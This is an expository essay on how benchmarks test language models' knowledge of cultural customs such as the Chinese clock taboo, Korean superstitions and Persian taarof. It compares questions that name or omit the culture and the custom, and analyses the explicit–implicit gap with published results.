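# Testing the cultural knowledge of language models with questions that do not name the culture or the custom

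## What a question about culture can name

A large language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text in response to a prompt, which is the text it receives, including any standing instructions from the developer. People use these models to plan trips, write letters and choose presents, and a good answer often depends on a norm, a shared expectation about how to behave in a situation. Norms differ between cultures, so researchers have written tests of how much models know about various cultures' customs. Many of these tests name the culture in the question. Others leave out the name of the culture or the custom and check whether the model brings up the custom without that help.

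A set of such questions with a scoring rule is a benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models and treats each as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that match the key exactly. Social scientists call the phenomenon a construct, a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly the way one measures height (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). Knowledge of Chinese customs is a construct, and a question about clocks as presents is one probe of it, meaning a question that tests whether a model has one particular piece of knowledge or skill.

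Probe questions are mainly multiple-choice or open-ended. In a multiple-choice question, the model picks from written options and a simple program compares its choice with the key. Scoring is easy, but the model is shown the right answer, and with four options random guessing scores 25% on average. In an open-ended question, the model writes its own answer. *MSQA* (2026), for instance, tests 21 models five times each on 1,064 open-ended questions about history, beliefs, customs, language and cultural products.

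When there are thousands of free-text answers to grade, the grader is often a second language model, called a model judge. Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents*, gave their judge the user's request, the norm that the request would violate and the model's reply. The judge returned 1 if the reply acknowledged the violation and 0 if not. Its task was easier than that of the model under test, because it was told which norm to look for. On a sample of only ten outcomes, the correlation between its verdicts and human ones was 0.999, but it was only 0.509 on whether the reply also guided the user towards something better. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, report a kappa of 0.85 between their judge and human graders, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected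 by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Countries in place of cultures

Nearly all of these tests sort customs by country. In a benchmark covering taboos from 77 countries and territories, He and colleagues justify this choice by citing established frameworks in cross-cultural research, Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions and Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. There is also a practical reason. To check the questions in *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) recruited people by nationality and by where they had lived before the age of 18. For most regions, the recruitment platform offered no finer categories.

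Anthropologists have long objected to this shortcut. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, argue that states are political constructions and that treating their borders as cultural borders hides ethnic, linguistic and religious differences within them. They would still keep the nation as one layer among several. Some test makers partly address the objection. For example, He and colleagues mark taboos that belong to a smaller group, such as the taboo among China's Tu people on eating horse, mule or donkey. Qiu and colleagues dropped norms on which people within a country disagreed substantially, which makes the questions cleaner but each country look more uniform than it is.

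The Chinese custom against giving clocks also has unclear boundaries. *Chinese Culture*, Scroope and Evason's entry in the Australian reference work Cultural Atlas, lists clocks as taboo gifts, along with scissors, umbrellas and green hats. Clocks are taboo because "to give a clock" (*sòng zhōng*) sounds like a phrase that, according to The World of Chinese (2018), refers to attending a parent or senior relative at the deathbed or funeral. The Korea Times (2025) notes that the pun works in both Mandarin and Cantonese, and extends the taboo to watches.

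It is less clear how far the custom reaches. The World of Chinese attributes it to "superstitious Chinese", so some recipients will not mind. The custom also extends beyond the People's Republic. In January 2015 the British transport minister, Susan Kramer, gave the mayor of Taipei a watch, apparently unaware of the taboo. Gulf News reported that the mayor joked about selling it for scrap and then had to apologise. The South China Morning Post quoted a former Taiwanese envoy, Stephen Chen, who objected that a pocket watch is not a clock. A wall clock for an old man's birthday avoids that dispute because it is plainly a clock, and it fits the pun, which is about the death of an elder.

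### Three kinds of naming

Suppose a user has bought a wall clock for a colleague's father, who is about to turn seventy, and wants a model to help with the card. The prompt can name the culture, name the custom, or say that culture matters without saying which culture or custom. Discussions of "explicit" and "implicit" questions tend not to distinguish these three features, but a writer can include or omit each one separately, which gives eight possible versions of the request. The table includes six of them.

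| Request | Culture label | Concept label | Culture instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| My colleague's father turns seventy on Saturday and I've bought him a wall clock. Can you write the card? | no | no | no |
| My colleague is Chinese. His father turns seventy on Saturday and I've bought him a wall clock. Can you write the card? | yes | no | no |
| My colleague's father turns seventy on Saturday and I've bought him a wall clock. I've heard that some people take a clock as a wish for death. Can you write the card? | no | yes | no |
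| My colleague's father turns seventy on Saturday and I've bought him a wall clock. Can you write the card? Please keep cultural differences in mind. | no | no | yes |
| My colleague is Chinese. His father turns seventy on Saturday and I've bought him a wall clock. Can you write the card? Please keep cultural differences in mind. | yes | no | yes |
| My colleague is Chinese and his father turns seventy on Saturday. Is it true that a clock is an unlucky present in China? | yes | yes | no |

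A culture label names the country, nationality or people, here "Chinese". A concept label names or states the custom. A culture instruction is a phrase like "keep cultural differences in mind". An unlabelled question lacks the culture label, the concept label or both, so "unlabelled" is ambiguous unless one says which labels are missing.

The versions require different amounts of work from the model. In the last row, it only has to confirm a fact. In the second, it has to infer an unmentioned custom from "Chinese" and "wall clock", then decide to warn a user who asked only for a birthday card. The third row includes the custom but not the family's background, so a sensible reply might ask about that background or suggest a safer present.

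Nothing in the first row points to China, and for most families in the world a cheerful card is the right answer. The model's response shows its default, the culture whose conventions it follows when the prompt points to none, but a failure to mention the taboo is not evidence that it does not know the taboo. To make this version a fair test of the clock custom, the writer has to add a cue, a detail that lets a reader infer the culture without naming it. For example, the user might mention that the family has asked guests to bring red envelopes. Tests that leave the custom unnamed, such as Nunchi-Bench for Korean customs and TaarofBench for Persian politeness, do not need such a cue, because a question can drop the concept label and keep the culture label.

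Published tests contain several of these combinations. Qiu and colleagues also have a clock question, in which a user wants a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby. Like the second row of the table, it names the country and the object but not the taboo. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) separates the labels more thoroughly. It uses about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, with no geographical markers in the stories themselves. In one, a dinner guest finishes everything on his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal, and the model has to say whether this was acceptable. One condition adds the country (Egypt), another adds a rule of thumb (leave a little food to show appreciation), and a third adds the country and a broad value such as respect for the host's effort. The rule of thumb is a concept label without a culture label. A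 model given the rule only has to apply it, but the best models of the time still got fewer than 82% of the stories right, compared with more than 95% for people.

Qiu and colleagues measured the effect of the culture instruction on its own. They first ran their shopping requests with a standard opening instruction that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then added the words "with cultural and social awareness" and changed nothing else. The share of replies in which GPT-4 acknowledged the violated norm rose from 22% to 48%. For GPT-4o it rose from 18% to 27%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but the comparison is still useful. The added words contain no fact about any culture, so GPT-4 must already have known the norm in many of the cases it had missed. The effect was much smaller when GPT-4 worked as an agent operating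 a shopping website, where a similar addition raised the figure only from 5% to 7%.

### A typical labelled test

CulturalBench, built by Chiu and colleagues, is a good example of a test whose questions name the culture. It has 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions, on topics such as food, clothing, greetings and gifts. Paid contributors from each culture drew scenarios from their own experience, and an AI assistant turned these into questions with four options. Five people from the region then checked each question, which was kept only if at least four of them agreed on an answer.

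In one item, the reader learns that Russians avoid certain gifts as bad omens and must choose which of four things would be a very bad gift for a Russian friend: an even number of flowers, artwork, chocolate chip cookies or baseball caps. The question includes the culture label and most of the concept label, since it mentions a taboo on gifts and leaves only the item to find. In a clock question in this style, the reader would choose which present to avoid in China, with "a clock" among the options.

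The benchmark has an easy form, which shows the four options together, and a hard form, in which the model judges each option separately as true or false and gets credit only if all four answers are right. Random guessing would get a hard question right 6.25% of the time (0.5⁴). Chiu and colleagues put human accuracy at 92.4%. The best of the 29 models they tested, OpenAI's o1, scored 89.6% on the easy form and about 61% on the hard one.

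Chiu and colleagues suspect that models guess their way through the easy form, and they show that guessing can beat chance. They converted each country's name and each option into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with related meanings close together, and always chose the option closest to the country. This procedure does not use the question, but it scored 40.4%, where chance is 25%. It resembles a crude form of keyword matching, in which a model answers from the association between a name in the prompt and stored facts, without working out that those facts are relevant to the situation. The result does not prove that o1 answers this way. Part of the drop between the two forms is also arithmetic, because a model that got 88.5% of single judgements right, with its errors scattered at random, would get all four right only about 61% of the time.

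### Two ways a test can fail

Educational testing has terms for what may be wrong here. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two threats to the meaning of a score. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something unrelated to the construct raises or lowers the score. In a history exam, for example, difficult prose lowers the marks of poor readers who know the history, while stray clues in the wording raise the marks of people who do not know it.

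Labelled questions, which name the culture or custom, mainly risk leaving out part of the ability being tested. A model can confirm that clocks are unlucky presents in China and still write a card to accompany a clock for a Chinese colleague's father without mentioning the problem. If a test is meant to measure how well a model helps people across cultures, using only direct questions leaves out the step of recognising that a custom applies.

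Unlabelled questions restore that step and mainly run the second risk. If the user adds, "Could anything about a clock upset him?", a model may find the taboo because of that hint. This is leakage, wording that gives away the norm or the expected answer. The opposite error is as easy to make. A model that knows the custom may fail because the cue was too faint, or because it simply wrote the card the user asked for. Messick warns that tests rich in context are especially exposed to this risk, since people use clues to work through complex situations, and it matters whether those clues belong to the construct.

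The division is one of emphasis, since Messick holds that both threats operate in every assessment. The 40.4% that Chiu and colleagues got from country names alone is irrelevant easiness in a labelled test. Messick also says that what counts as irrelevant is contentious. In his example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas looks like contamination in a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader ability that American teachers call mathematical power. The relevance of noticing that a clock is a problem also depends on what is being tested. Noticing is most of what someone wants to measure when deciding whether to rely on a model's advice about presents. If the aim is to find out which customs the model has learned, the need to notice is a nuisance, because a model that fails to notice doesn't show what it knows.

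Bean and colleagues recommend that when a task depends on knowledge it does not aim to measure, researchers first test that knowledge directly, so that they do not mistake ignorance for another failing. For cultural questions, this means asking the clock question in more than one version. The explicit–implicit gap is the difference in score between a version that names the culture and one that does not. If a model fails even when the prompt names both China and the taboo, it probably lacks the fact. If it succeeds there but fails once the culture label is removed, it has the fact, but it is still unclear whether the model missed a fair cue or the prompt did not contain one.

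## Why test writers leave the custom unnamed

Direct questions about customs are easy to write and easy to mark, so test writers need a reason to do without them. Their argument is scattered over several papers. Put together, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a prompt names a culture or a custom, a model can retrieve the right fact by association, without working out that the fact matters in the situation.
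2. People who ask a model for help seldom name the custom that matters.
3. A model can know a custom and still fail to apply it.
4. So a good score on questions that name the custom does not show that the model would handle the custom competently in use.

The first premise holds better for some customs than for others. The second is mostly asserted without evidence, and the third has good support.

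### Retrieval by association

Chiu and colleagues scored 40.4% by matching country names to answer options without reading the question, which shows that association alone can produce some correct answers. If models rely partly on association, they should do worse with things that people seldom write about. Li, Wang and colleagues found signs of this in *How Well Do LLMs Identify Cultural Unity in Diversity?* (2024). They gave models a traditional garment or dish from one country and asked which of two items from another country plays the more similar role. For the American bridal veil, the right match is the honggaitou, a veil that Chinese brides wear, and the wrong one is the cheongsam, a dress. The models (GPT-3.5 and two small Llama models, all old by now) had trouble with items that appear on few web pages.

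Association can also lead a model to the wrong fact. In *Nunchi-Bench*, a test about Korean superstitions, Kim and Lee (2025) asked twelve models what people in Korean culture are believed to turn into if they lie down right after a meal. The answer is a cow, but most of the models chose a pig or a snake, even though the question included the word "Korean". An English speaker might well guess a pig too, because pigs are associated with overeating.

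Omitting the names does not rule out this kind of retrieval. A question that mentions neither Korea nor the superstition about seaweed soup still has to mention the soup and the exam, and those two words together may be enough for a model to recall the superstition. The first premise therefore gives a reason to expect questions to be easier when they include the names, but it does not show that a model must reason about the situation when they are absent.

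### Whether people name the custom

The people who most need a warning about a custom cannot name it, because they have never heard of it. A user who knows that clocks are a bad present in China, for example, is unlikely to ask for a card to go with one. Many of the questions in Kim and Lee's test come from someone unfamiliar with Korean culture who is about to break a superstition without realising it. The makers of these tests offer no usage data on how common such users are.

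The closest available figures come from Australia. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from people who shared their chats in return for free access. A classifier marked 1,288 of them, about 3.4%, as related to Australia, using a broad definition that included any explicit mention of an Australian place, company, law, sport or currency. The classifier found nothing that clearly placed the other 96.6% in Australia.

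The figure only weakly supports the premise. It counts mentions of a country, while the premise is about customs. Many of the conversations gave no reason to mention Australia, since translation, fiction and computer programming were among the most common tasks. The count also misses mentions of other cultures. A user in Sydney who asked about a Korean roommate's exam would not be counted among the 1,288, even though she had named the relevant culture. Such cases may not be rare, since nearly four in ten of the conversations were in languages other than English. The users were also self-selected, because they had agreed to share their logs in exchange for free access.

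A proper test would collect requests in which a custom matters and count how many of them name it. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) offers a possible model. It includes instructions for judging whether a real user's query needs context, such as the user's background or location, before anyone can answer it well. Sorting requests in the same way for customs would supply the missing total of requests in which a custom matters.

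Realism is so far a much better reason to leave out the name of the custom than to leave out the name of the culture. People naturally say "my Korean roommate" or "my wife's Iranian parents", and they can do so without knowing any Korean or Iranian customs. The most realistic question may therefore be one that names the culture and leaves the model to identify the custom.

### Knowing a superstition and missing it

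Nunchi-Bench is the fullest test of the third premise. Kim and Lee collected 35 superstitions from Korean books and news articles and turned them into a fill-in-the-blank quiz for 33 Koreans in their twenties. They kept the 31 that more than half of the participants could complete. They used these to write 31 multiple-choice questions, 92 "trap" questions and 124 "interpretation" questions.

The belief that writing a name in red brings death shows how the three question types differ. In the multiple-choice question, the model chooses whether writing your name in red ink symbolises death, good luck, honour or a new beginning in Korean culture. In the trap question, a friend loves red, and the user asks whether it would be okay for the name on her birthday cake. The friend's taste is the trap because it gives the model a reason to say yes. In the interpretation question, the user has begun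 signing an autograph with a red pen and asks why the fan who requested it hesitated and refused.

The trap and interpretation questions come in English and Korean, each with and without a statement that the people involved are Korean. None of them states the superstition. A model's free-text answer earns 2 points if it mentions the specific superstition, 1 if it mentions cultural differences only in general, 0 if it mentions neither, and -1 if it gives wrong or irrelevant cultural information. The maximum score is 184 points for the trap questions and 248 for the interpretation questions.

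GPT-4 Turbo awarded the points. In a first trial, it agreed with human raters on only 26 of 40 trap answers. For example, it wrongly gave a point for cultural awareness to a model that had suggested adding a birthstone to a ring engraved with the unlucky number 4. After two rounds of changes to its instructions, it agreed with the raters on 27 of 30 trap answers.

The table gives the English scores of two leading models from the original test and three that Kim and Lee added later.

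| Model | Multiple choice (of 31) | Traps without "Korean" (of 184) | Traps with "Korean" (of 184) | Interpretation without "Korean" (of 248) | Interpretation with "Korean" (of 248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 25 | 16 | 93 | 75 | 184 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 30 | 22 | 92 | 95 | 184 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 29 | 51 | 133 | 144 | 235 |
| Claude 4 Opus (2025) | 30 | 44 | 116 | 145 | 223 |
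| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 31 | 78 | 155 | 148 | 236 |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 30 of the 31 multiple-choice questions correctly, but scored 92 of 184 on traps that mention a Korean and 22 of 184 on the same traps without the word "Korean". The difference between 92 and 22 is an explicit–implicit gap. The comparison between 30 of 31 and 92 of 184 is more relevant to the third premise, because both sets of prompts name the culture and the traps leave out only the superstition.

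One example is a question about seaweed soup, which Koreans are said to avoid before an exam because seaweed is slippery. Most of the models picked the right answer when asked about the belief directly. In the trap question, the user wants to make the soup on exam day for a Korean roommate who loves it and has been stressed about her exams. GPT-3.5 Turbo called this a great idea and recommended the soup as light and nutritious food for important days.

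Stronger evidence comes from a Korean saying that an apple eaten at night is poison. Most models chose "as poison" from four options, but all twelve failed a trap question in which the user planned to serve apples to Korean relatives in the evening. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus called apples a great dessert for a mother-in-law who likes fruit and has no allergies. When asked an interpretation question on the same topic, it explained that some Koreans believe apples eaten in the evening cause indigestion. Both prompts asked for a free-text answer and mentioned that the people were Korean. But in the interpretation question someone had already reacted badly, so the model had something to explain. In the trap question the user saw no problem, and the model didn't point one out.

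The totals follow the same pattern. With the culture named, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro both earned about 74% of the available points on interpretation questions and about 50% on traps. Kim and Lee could not adapt eight of the 31 topics to the trap format, but the missing topics seem unlikely to explain a difference this large.

Newer models do much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from May 2025, answered every multiple-choice question correctly in both languages and earned 84% of the points on traps with "Korean" in them. On traps without the word, it earned 42%, compared with 12% for its predecessor. The difference between scores on multiple-choice questions and on traps with "Korean" thus shrank within about a year, but the explicit–implicit gap did not, at 77 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

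Kim and Lee checked the questions by asking Korean participants whether each one was related to a Korean superstition, and kept 247 of 256. A weakness of this check is that they did not ask whether a Korean friend would mind red icing on her cake. A score of 0 therefore means that a model did not mention the belief, but it is less clear that the advice was bad.

Other work also supports the third premise. When Qiu and colleagues added an instruction that contained no cultural facts, the share of violated norms that GPT-4 acknowledged more than doubled. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) found in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* that models could infer a user's country from hints and recall its units of measurement, but often answered in other units unless told to reason in steps.

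Models may still lack much of the knowledge they need. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared estimates from four leading models with survey ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. The models severely underestimated how much societies differ, and for many scenarios they were poor at identifying which societies found the behaviour more acceptable. The third premise is only that a model *can* have learned a custom and still miss it. Such misses are easier to find with a superstition that most young Koreans can recite. With less documented norms, models may more often fail because they never learned the norm.

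### Taarof and the limits of naming a country

Superstitions attach to particular objects, such as red ink or seaweed soup. Taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, covers a much wider range of behaviour. An Iranian taxi driver may tell a passenger to be his guest, and the passenger is expected to insist on paying. Similar expectations apply to invitations, gifts, compliments and offers of help.

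*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) presents TaarofBench, a set of 450 role-play scenarios that native speakers reviewed. About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof. In the rest it would be out of place, as when an employee offers the boss a special tea from her own culture and a refusal could seem disrespectful. In each scenario the model plays one of the people and writes the next line of the conversation. GPT-4 then judges whether the line matches the expected behaviour. Its judgments agreed with human ones in 94% of 50 sampled cases.

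The prompt template in the appendix never names or describes taarof. It places the model in a role-play set "in Iran", assigns the two roles, and quotes what the other person says. So the prompt has a culture label but no concept label or culture instruction.

The five models responded appropriately in only 34% to 42% of the scenarios that called for taarof. Native Persian speakers did so in 81.8%, people of Iranian heritage in 60.0% and non-Iranians in 42.3%, with eleven people in each group. The models scored between 76% and 93% on scenarios where taarof was out of place. Someone who accepted every offer and thanked people for every compliment would get roughly the same pattern of scores, which suggests that the models followed a default and adjusted little for Iran.

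These scores alone do not support the third premise, since the non-Iranians did about as badly as the models and most of them presumably did not know the custom. The evidence for hidden knowledge comes from two further experiments. In the first, the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, still without naming taarof. Every model became more accurate in scenarios where taarof was expected, with gains of 11 to 33 percentage points. DeepSeek V3 went from 36.6% to 68.6%. The translation added no description of the custom, so the model must have had some ability that the English prompt did not bring out.

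Following a custom in conversation might be different from knowing its rule. Conversations written in Persian probably contain many polite refusals, and a model could reproduce them without identifying the custom behind them, taarof. This may be enough for a conversation partner, since Persian speakers themselves learn taarof through years of immersion rather than instruction. It would not be enough for a model advising a foreign guest on how to behave in Tehran.

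In the second experiment, Gohari Sadr and colleagues added twelve worked examples to the English prompt, one for each topic in the benchmark. The accuracy of Llama 3, a small model from Meta, rose from 37.2% to 57.6% where taarof was expected. The researchers take this as a sign of latent cultural knowledge. The inference is weaker than it is for translation, because a model that sees several people decline an offer before accepting it can copy the pattern without having already known it.

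The researchers also removed "in Iran" from the English prompts. If a culture label prompts a model to retrieve the relevant custom, accuracy should fall without it. Accuracy fell by 11.7 points for Llama 3 and by 4.5 for Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with further training on Persian text. It hardly changed for the three larger models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. This is a problem for the first premise, at least for customs like taarof, because the larger models made little use of the label.

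"Korean" helped much more in Nunchi-Bench than "Iran" did in TaarofBench, plausibly because "Korean", "seaweed soup" and "exam" together point to a single fact, while "Iran" and an offer of coffee don't point to anything so specific. The difference in tasks may also matter, since a model giving advice in Nunchi-Bench has room to add a remark about culture, whereas in TaarofBench it has to behave like someone in the scene. This evidence suggests that naming the culture helps a model most when the custom is a well-known fact about something that can be named.

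### The answer format as a rival explanation

The main objection to the third premise is that the comparison behind it also changes the question format. The model can pick the right answer from the options in a multiple-choice question but has to produce it in a trap question. Gemini 1.5 Pro's fall from 30 of 31 to half marks could therefore be due mostly to the format rather than to whether the question states the custom. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) found in *The Culture Within* that format clearly matters. With the country named in both formats, three models chose the right one of two options 75.6% to 87.3% of the time but gave suitable free-text advice only 58.2% to 74.5% of the time.

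*CultureForest* (2026), a benchmark of 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions, presents each scenario in three formats. Each question is based on three norms from the Cultural Atlas. In one example, a young Afghan man at an engagement party in Kabul wants to greet a female cousin. The relevant norms are to use the right hand, to avoid physical contact between men and women in front of others, and not to wink at someone of the opposite sex. The question names the place and the people but states none of these norms.

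At the Easy level, the model chooses among four descriptions of what the man might do, only one of which respects all three norms. At the Medium level, it judges each description separately, as in the hard form of CulturalBench. At the Hard level, it gets no options and has to describe how he should greet her. A small model trained for this task then classifies the reply as satisfying, violating or neutral towards each norm.

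OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 92.4 on Easy, 53.3 on Medium and 51.3 on Hard. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.6, 52.2 and 56.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.3, 50.6 and 57.1. The lower scores on Medium and Hard don't necessarily show a decline in one ability, because the three levels use different scales. Easy and Medium report accuracy, with chance at 25% and 6.25%, while Hard runs from -100 to 100.

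The Hard scores make the replies look worse than they were. GPT-5.2's replies satisfied about 66% to 70% of the norms, depending on how strict the norm was, violated fewer than 1%, and were neutral on the rest. The scoring rule counts a neutral reply as half a violation. A reply that told the young man to put his hand on his heart and smile, without mentioning winking, could therefore lose points on the winking norm even though the man would have behaved well. Medium also exaggerates the difficulty, for the same arithmetical reason as CulturalBench's hard form.

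Even with these allowances, the results partly support the objection. All three levels leave the norms unstated, yet leading models score above 91% when they can compare the options, so leaving the custom unnamed does not by itself make a question hard. In the Afghan example, the wording of the correct option leaks the answer, since a model could choose it only because the man wants his gesture to be "consistent with cultural expectations".

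So a fall from multiple-choice to free-text scores cannot show that a model knows a custom and fails to apply it. The apple questions avoid this problem because both are open-ended. *CultureForest* avoids it in a different way, by staying at the Medium level and checking separately what each model knows. The check presents a norm as a statement, then presents its negation. A model counts as knowing the norm only if it calls the first true and the second false. The accuracy on the benchmark can then be split up as

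P(correct) = Σₖ P(correct | k) × P(k),

where *k* is the share of a question's three norms that the model knows (0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1). P(k) describes how much the model knows, and P(correct | k) describes how well it does with a given amount of knowledge.

The leading models were more accurate when they knew at least two of the three norms. But knowledge did not determine their ranking, since GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of them although it knew the smallest share of the norms. Among Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, knowing the norms made almost no difference to the accuracy of the two smallest, which have 0.8 and 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It began to make a clear difference at 4 billion.

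This comparison also has a weakness, since the norms within a model's knowledge may come from countries whose questions are easier for other reasons. In a more direct experiment, the researchers then put all three norms in the prompt, which in effect adds the concept labels, and gave the models the Medium questions again. Accuracy rose, but the leading models made similar gains and stayed in roughly the same order. *CultureForest* concludes that the main bottleneck shifts from having the knowledge to using it. That fits the results of NormAd, where models made mistakes even when the prompt stated the relevant rule.

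Some of the remaining errors probably have little to do with culture. The question generation process deliberately added irrelevant details to the scenarios, and Medium requires four correct judgments in a row. A model that has been given the norms can still lose track of the details in a scenario such as a busy family party. But the experiment does show that ignorance cannot explain every failure, which is enough to support the third premise.

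### Telling keyword matching from recall

A model can answer direct questions about a custom and still overlook that custom when a user is about to break it, so success on direct questions is some evidence of competence but not enough. Across the twelve models in the original Nunchi-Bench test, English multiple-choice scores had a correlation of 0.70 with scores on traps that left out the word "Korean". Their correlation with scores on traps that included the word was 0.47, which could easily be chance with only twelve models.

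Retrieval by association is acceptable in itself. A Korean who hears about seaweed soup on the morning of an exam presumably remembers the superstition in much the same way. Retrieval becomes keyword matching when the name alone determines the answer. A single question can rarely distinguish keyword matching from proper recall, because both lead to the same warning about the soup.

A second question that also mentions Iran, but in which the custom does not apply, would distinguish a model that knows when taarof is expected from one that refuses every offer as soon as it sees "Iran". TaarofBench has such questions in its scenarios where taarof is out of place. Gohari Sadr and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on pairs of suitable and unsuitable replies, and the results on 105 scenarios kept out of the training show why both kinds of question are needed. Where taarof was expected, the share of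 suitable replies rose from 37.2% to 79.5%. That rise alone could mean that the model had learned to be modest in all circumstances. But its accuracy also rose where taarof was out of place, from 63.0% to 70.4%, or from 17 to 19 of 27 scenarios. These numbers are too small to establish an improvement, but they are evidence against the model simply refusing everything.

Nunchi-Bench has no comparable controls. Its scoring rewards a model for mentioning the right superstition, and some superstition is relevant in every trap. A model that added a note about Korean beliefs whenever it saw the word "Korean" might score well but annoy users. Suitable controls would be simple to write. The user could make seaweed soup for the same Korean roommate the week after her exams, or on exam day for a roommate from Brazil. A model that applies the superstition should warn the user only in the original case.

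Test writers can also check a model's knowledge by moving the custom away from its usual wording. The superstition is usually about ink, but Kim and Lee's question is about icing on a cake. A model that has only stored a link between "Korean" and "red ink" may miss the connection.

It also helps to look at the reasons a model gives, because it can answer a question that leaves the custom unnamed correctly without relying on knowledge of the custom. In one CultureForest question, a foreign businessperson asks a Nepali company for a lower price after both sides have confirmed the deal. This breaks a norm against pushing for more once a price has been agreed. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly judged the behaviour inappropriate, although the knowledge check had credited it with at most one of the question's three norms. It reasoned from good faith, respect for hierarchy and the risk of embarrassing the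 senior manager, which would apply in many countries. In TaarofBench, GPT-4o insisted on paying for dinner, as taarof requires, but explained that it was customary for the man to pay. The scenario had not said that the model was playing a man. That reason would also have given it no grounds to insist if both diners had been men, although taarof would still have required it to.

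## What changes when the culture is not named

To measure how much a culture label helps, researchers ask a model the same question with and without the label and compare the scores. If nothing else in the prompt changes, any difference beyond chance must come from the label. Leading models lost about half their points or more on the trap questions in Nunchi-Bench when the word "Korean" was removed, while removing "in Iran" hardly affected the larger models in TaarofBench. The effect of a label clearly depends on the question, and some larger experiments help show how.

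### A formula for the gap

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026) named the explicit–implicit gap and gave a formula for it in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. In their opening example, they asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked what colour a pumpkin is in Japan, it answered green, the colour of most pumpkins there. The model had the fact, but asking in Japanese without naming Japan was not enough to bring it out.

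The researchers tested seven models in five languages and paired each language with one country: English with the United States, French with France, Russian with Russia, Turkish with Turkey and Bengali with Bangladesh. Every question has two options, one of which is usually American. Some questions ask the model to guess something about the user, such as whether he lives in Chicago or Istanbul, or is named Sergey or Bill. Others ask about customs, such as whether rakı or whiskey is the most common alcoholic drink "around here". The rest come from CulturalBench, with country names removed. Each question exists in English and in the local language, with and without the sentence "I live in [country]" at the start.

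The formula for the gap is

Gap = E[1{ŷ(c ∘ x) = y}] − E[1{ŷ(x′) = y′}].

Here x is a question in English, c is the sentence "I live in Turkey" (or another country), and c ∘ x is the question with that sentence in front. x′ is the translated question without the sentence. The model's answer is ŷ, and y and y′ are the answers that fit the country. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all questions. A model that gets 90% right in English with the sentence and 60% right in Turkish without it has a gap of 30 points.

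This is not quite the paired comparison, because the language changes along with the label. If A stands for accuracy, the gap for Turkey splits into

Gap = [A(English, label) − A(Turkish, label)] + [A(Turkish, label) − A(Turkish, no label)].

When the questions in both languages include the label, the difference between English and Turkish results mostly reflects how well the model handles Turkish. The effect of the label is the difference between results on Turkish questions with and without it. A model that reads Bengali badly could therefore have a large gap for Bangladesh even if the label helped it little.

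### How large the gap is

The table gives the gaps that Veselovsky and colleagues found, in percentage points. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Bangladesh | France | Russia | Turkey | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 68 | 28 | 13 | 24 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27 | 34 | 39 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18 | 24 | 16 | 23 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction training | 57 | 53 | 23 | 44 | 16 |
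| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 32 | 47 | 20 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | 25 | 9 | 11 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 34 |

Nearly all the gaps are above 10 points. The largest, 68 points, is for Aya, a model built to be multilingual. Since its accuracy with the label cannot have exceeded 100%, its accuracy in Bengali without the label was at most 32%, well below the 50% that guessing would give. Aya must therefore have tended to choose the option that did not fit Bangladesh, rather than guessing at random.

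Larger models had smaller gaps. The average gap was 35 points for the smaller Gemma and 22 for the larger one. For the instruction-trained Llamas, it was 37 points for the smaller model and 20 for the larger. All of these models date from 2024, and two pairs are weak evidence of a trend.

Oddly, the two strongest models have their largest gaps in the United States column. This column is also the cleanest comparison, since both versions of each question are in English and only the label differs. Veselovsky and colleagues suspect that English is so widely used that a question in English does not point to America. That seems right, since someone who asks in English whether he is more likely to live in Chicago or Istanbul could be from almost anywhere.

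Without a label, GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. The formula counts a refusal as a wrong answer, which widens the gap, but declining to guess where a stranger lives is little evidence of cultural ignorance. GPT-4o refused somewhat less often in the local languages, where the language was a hint.

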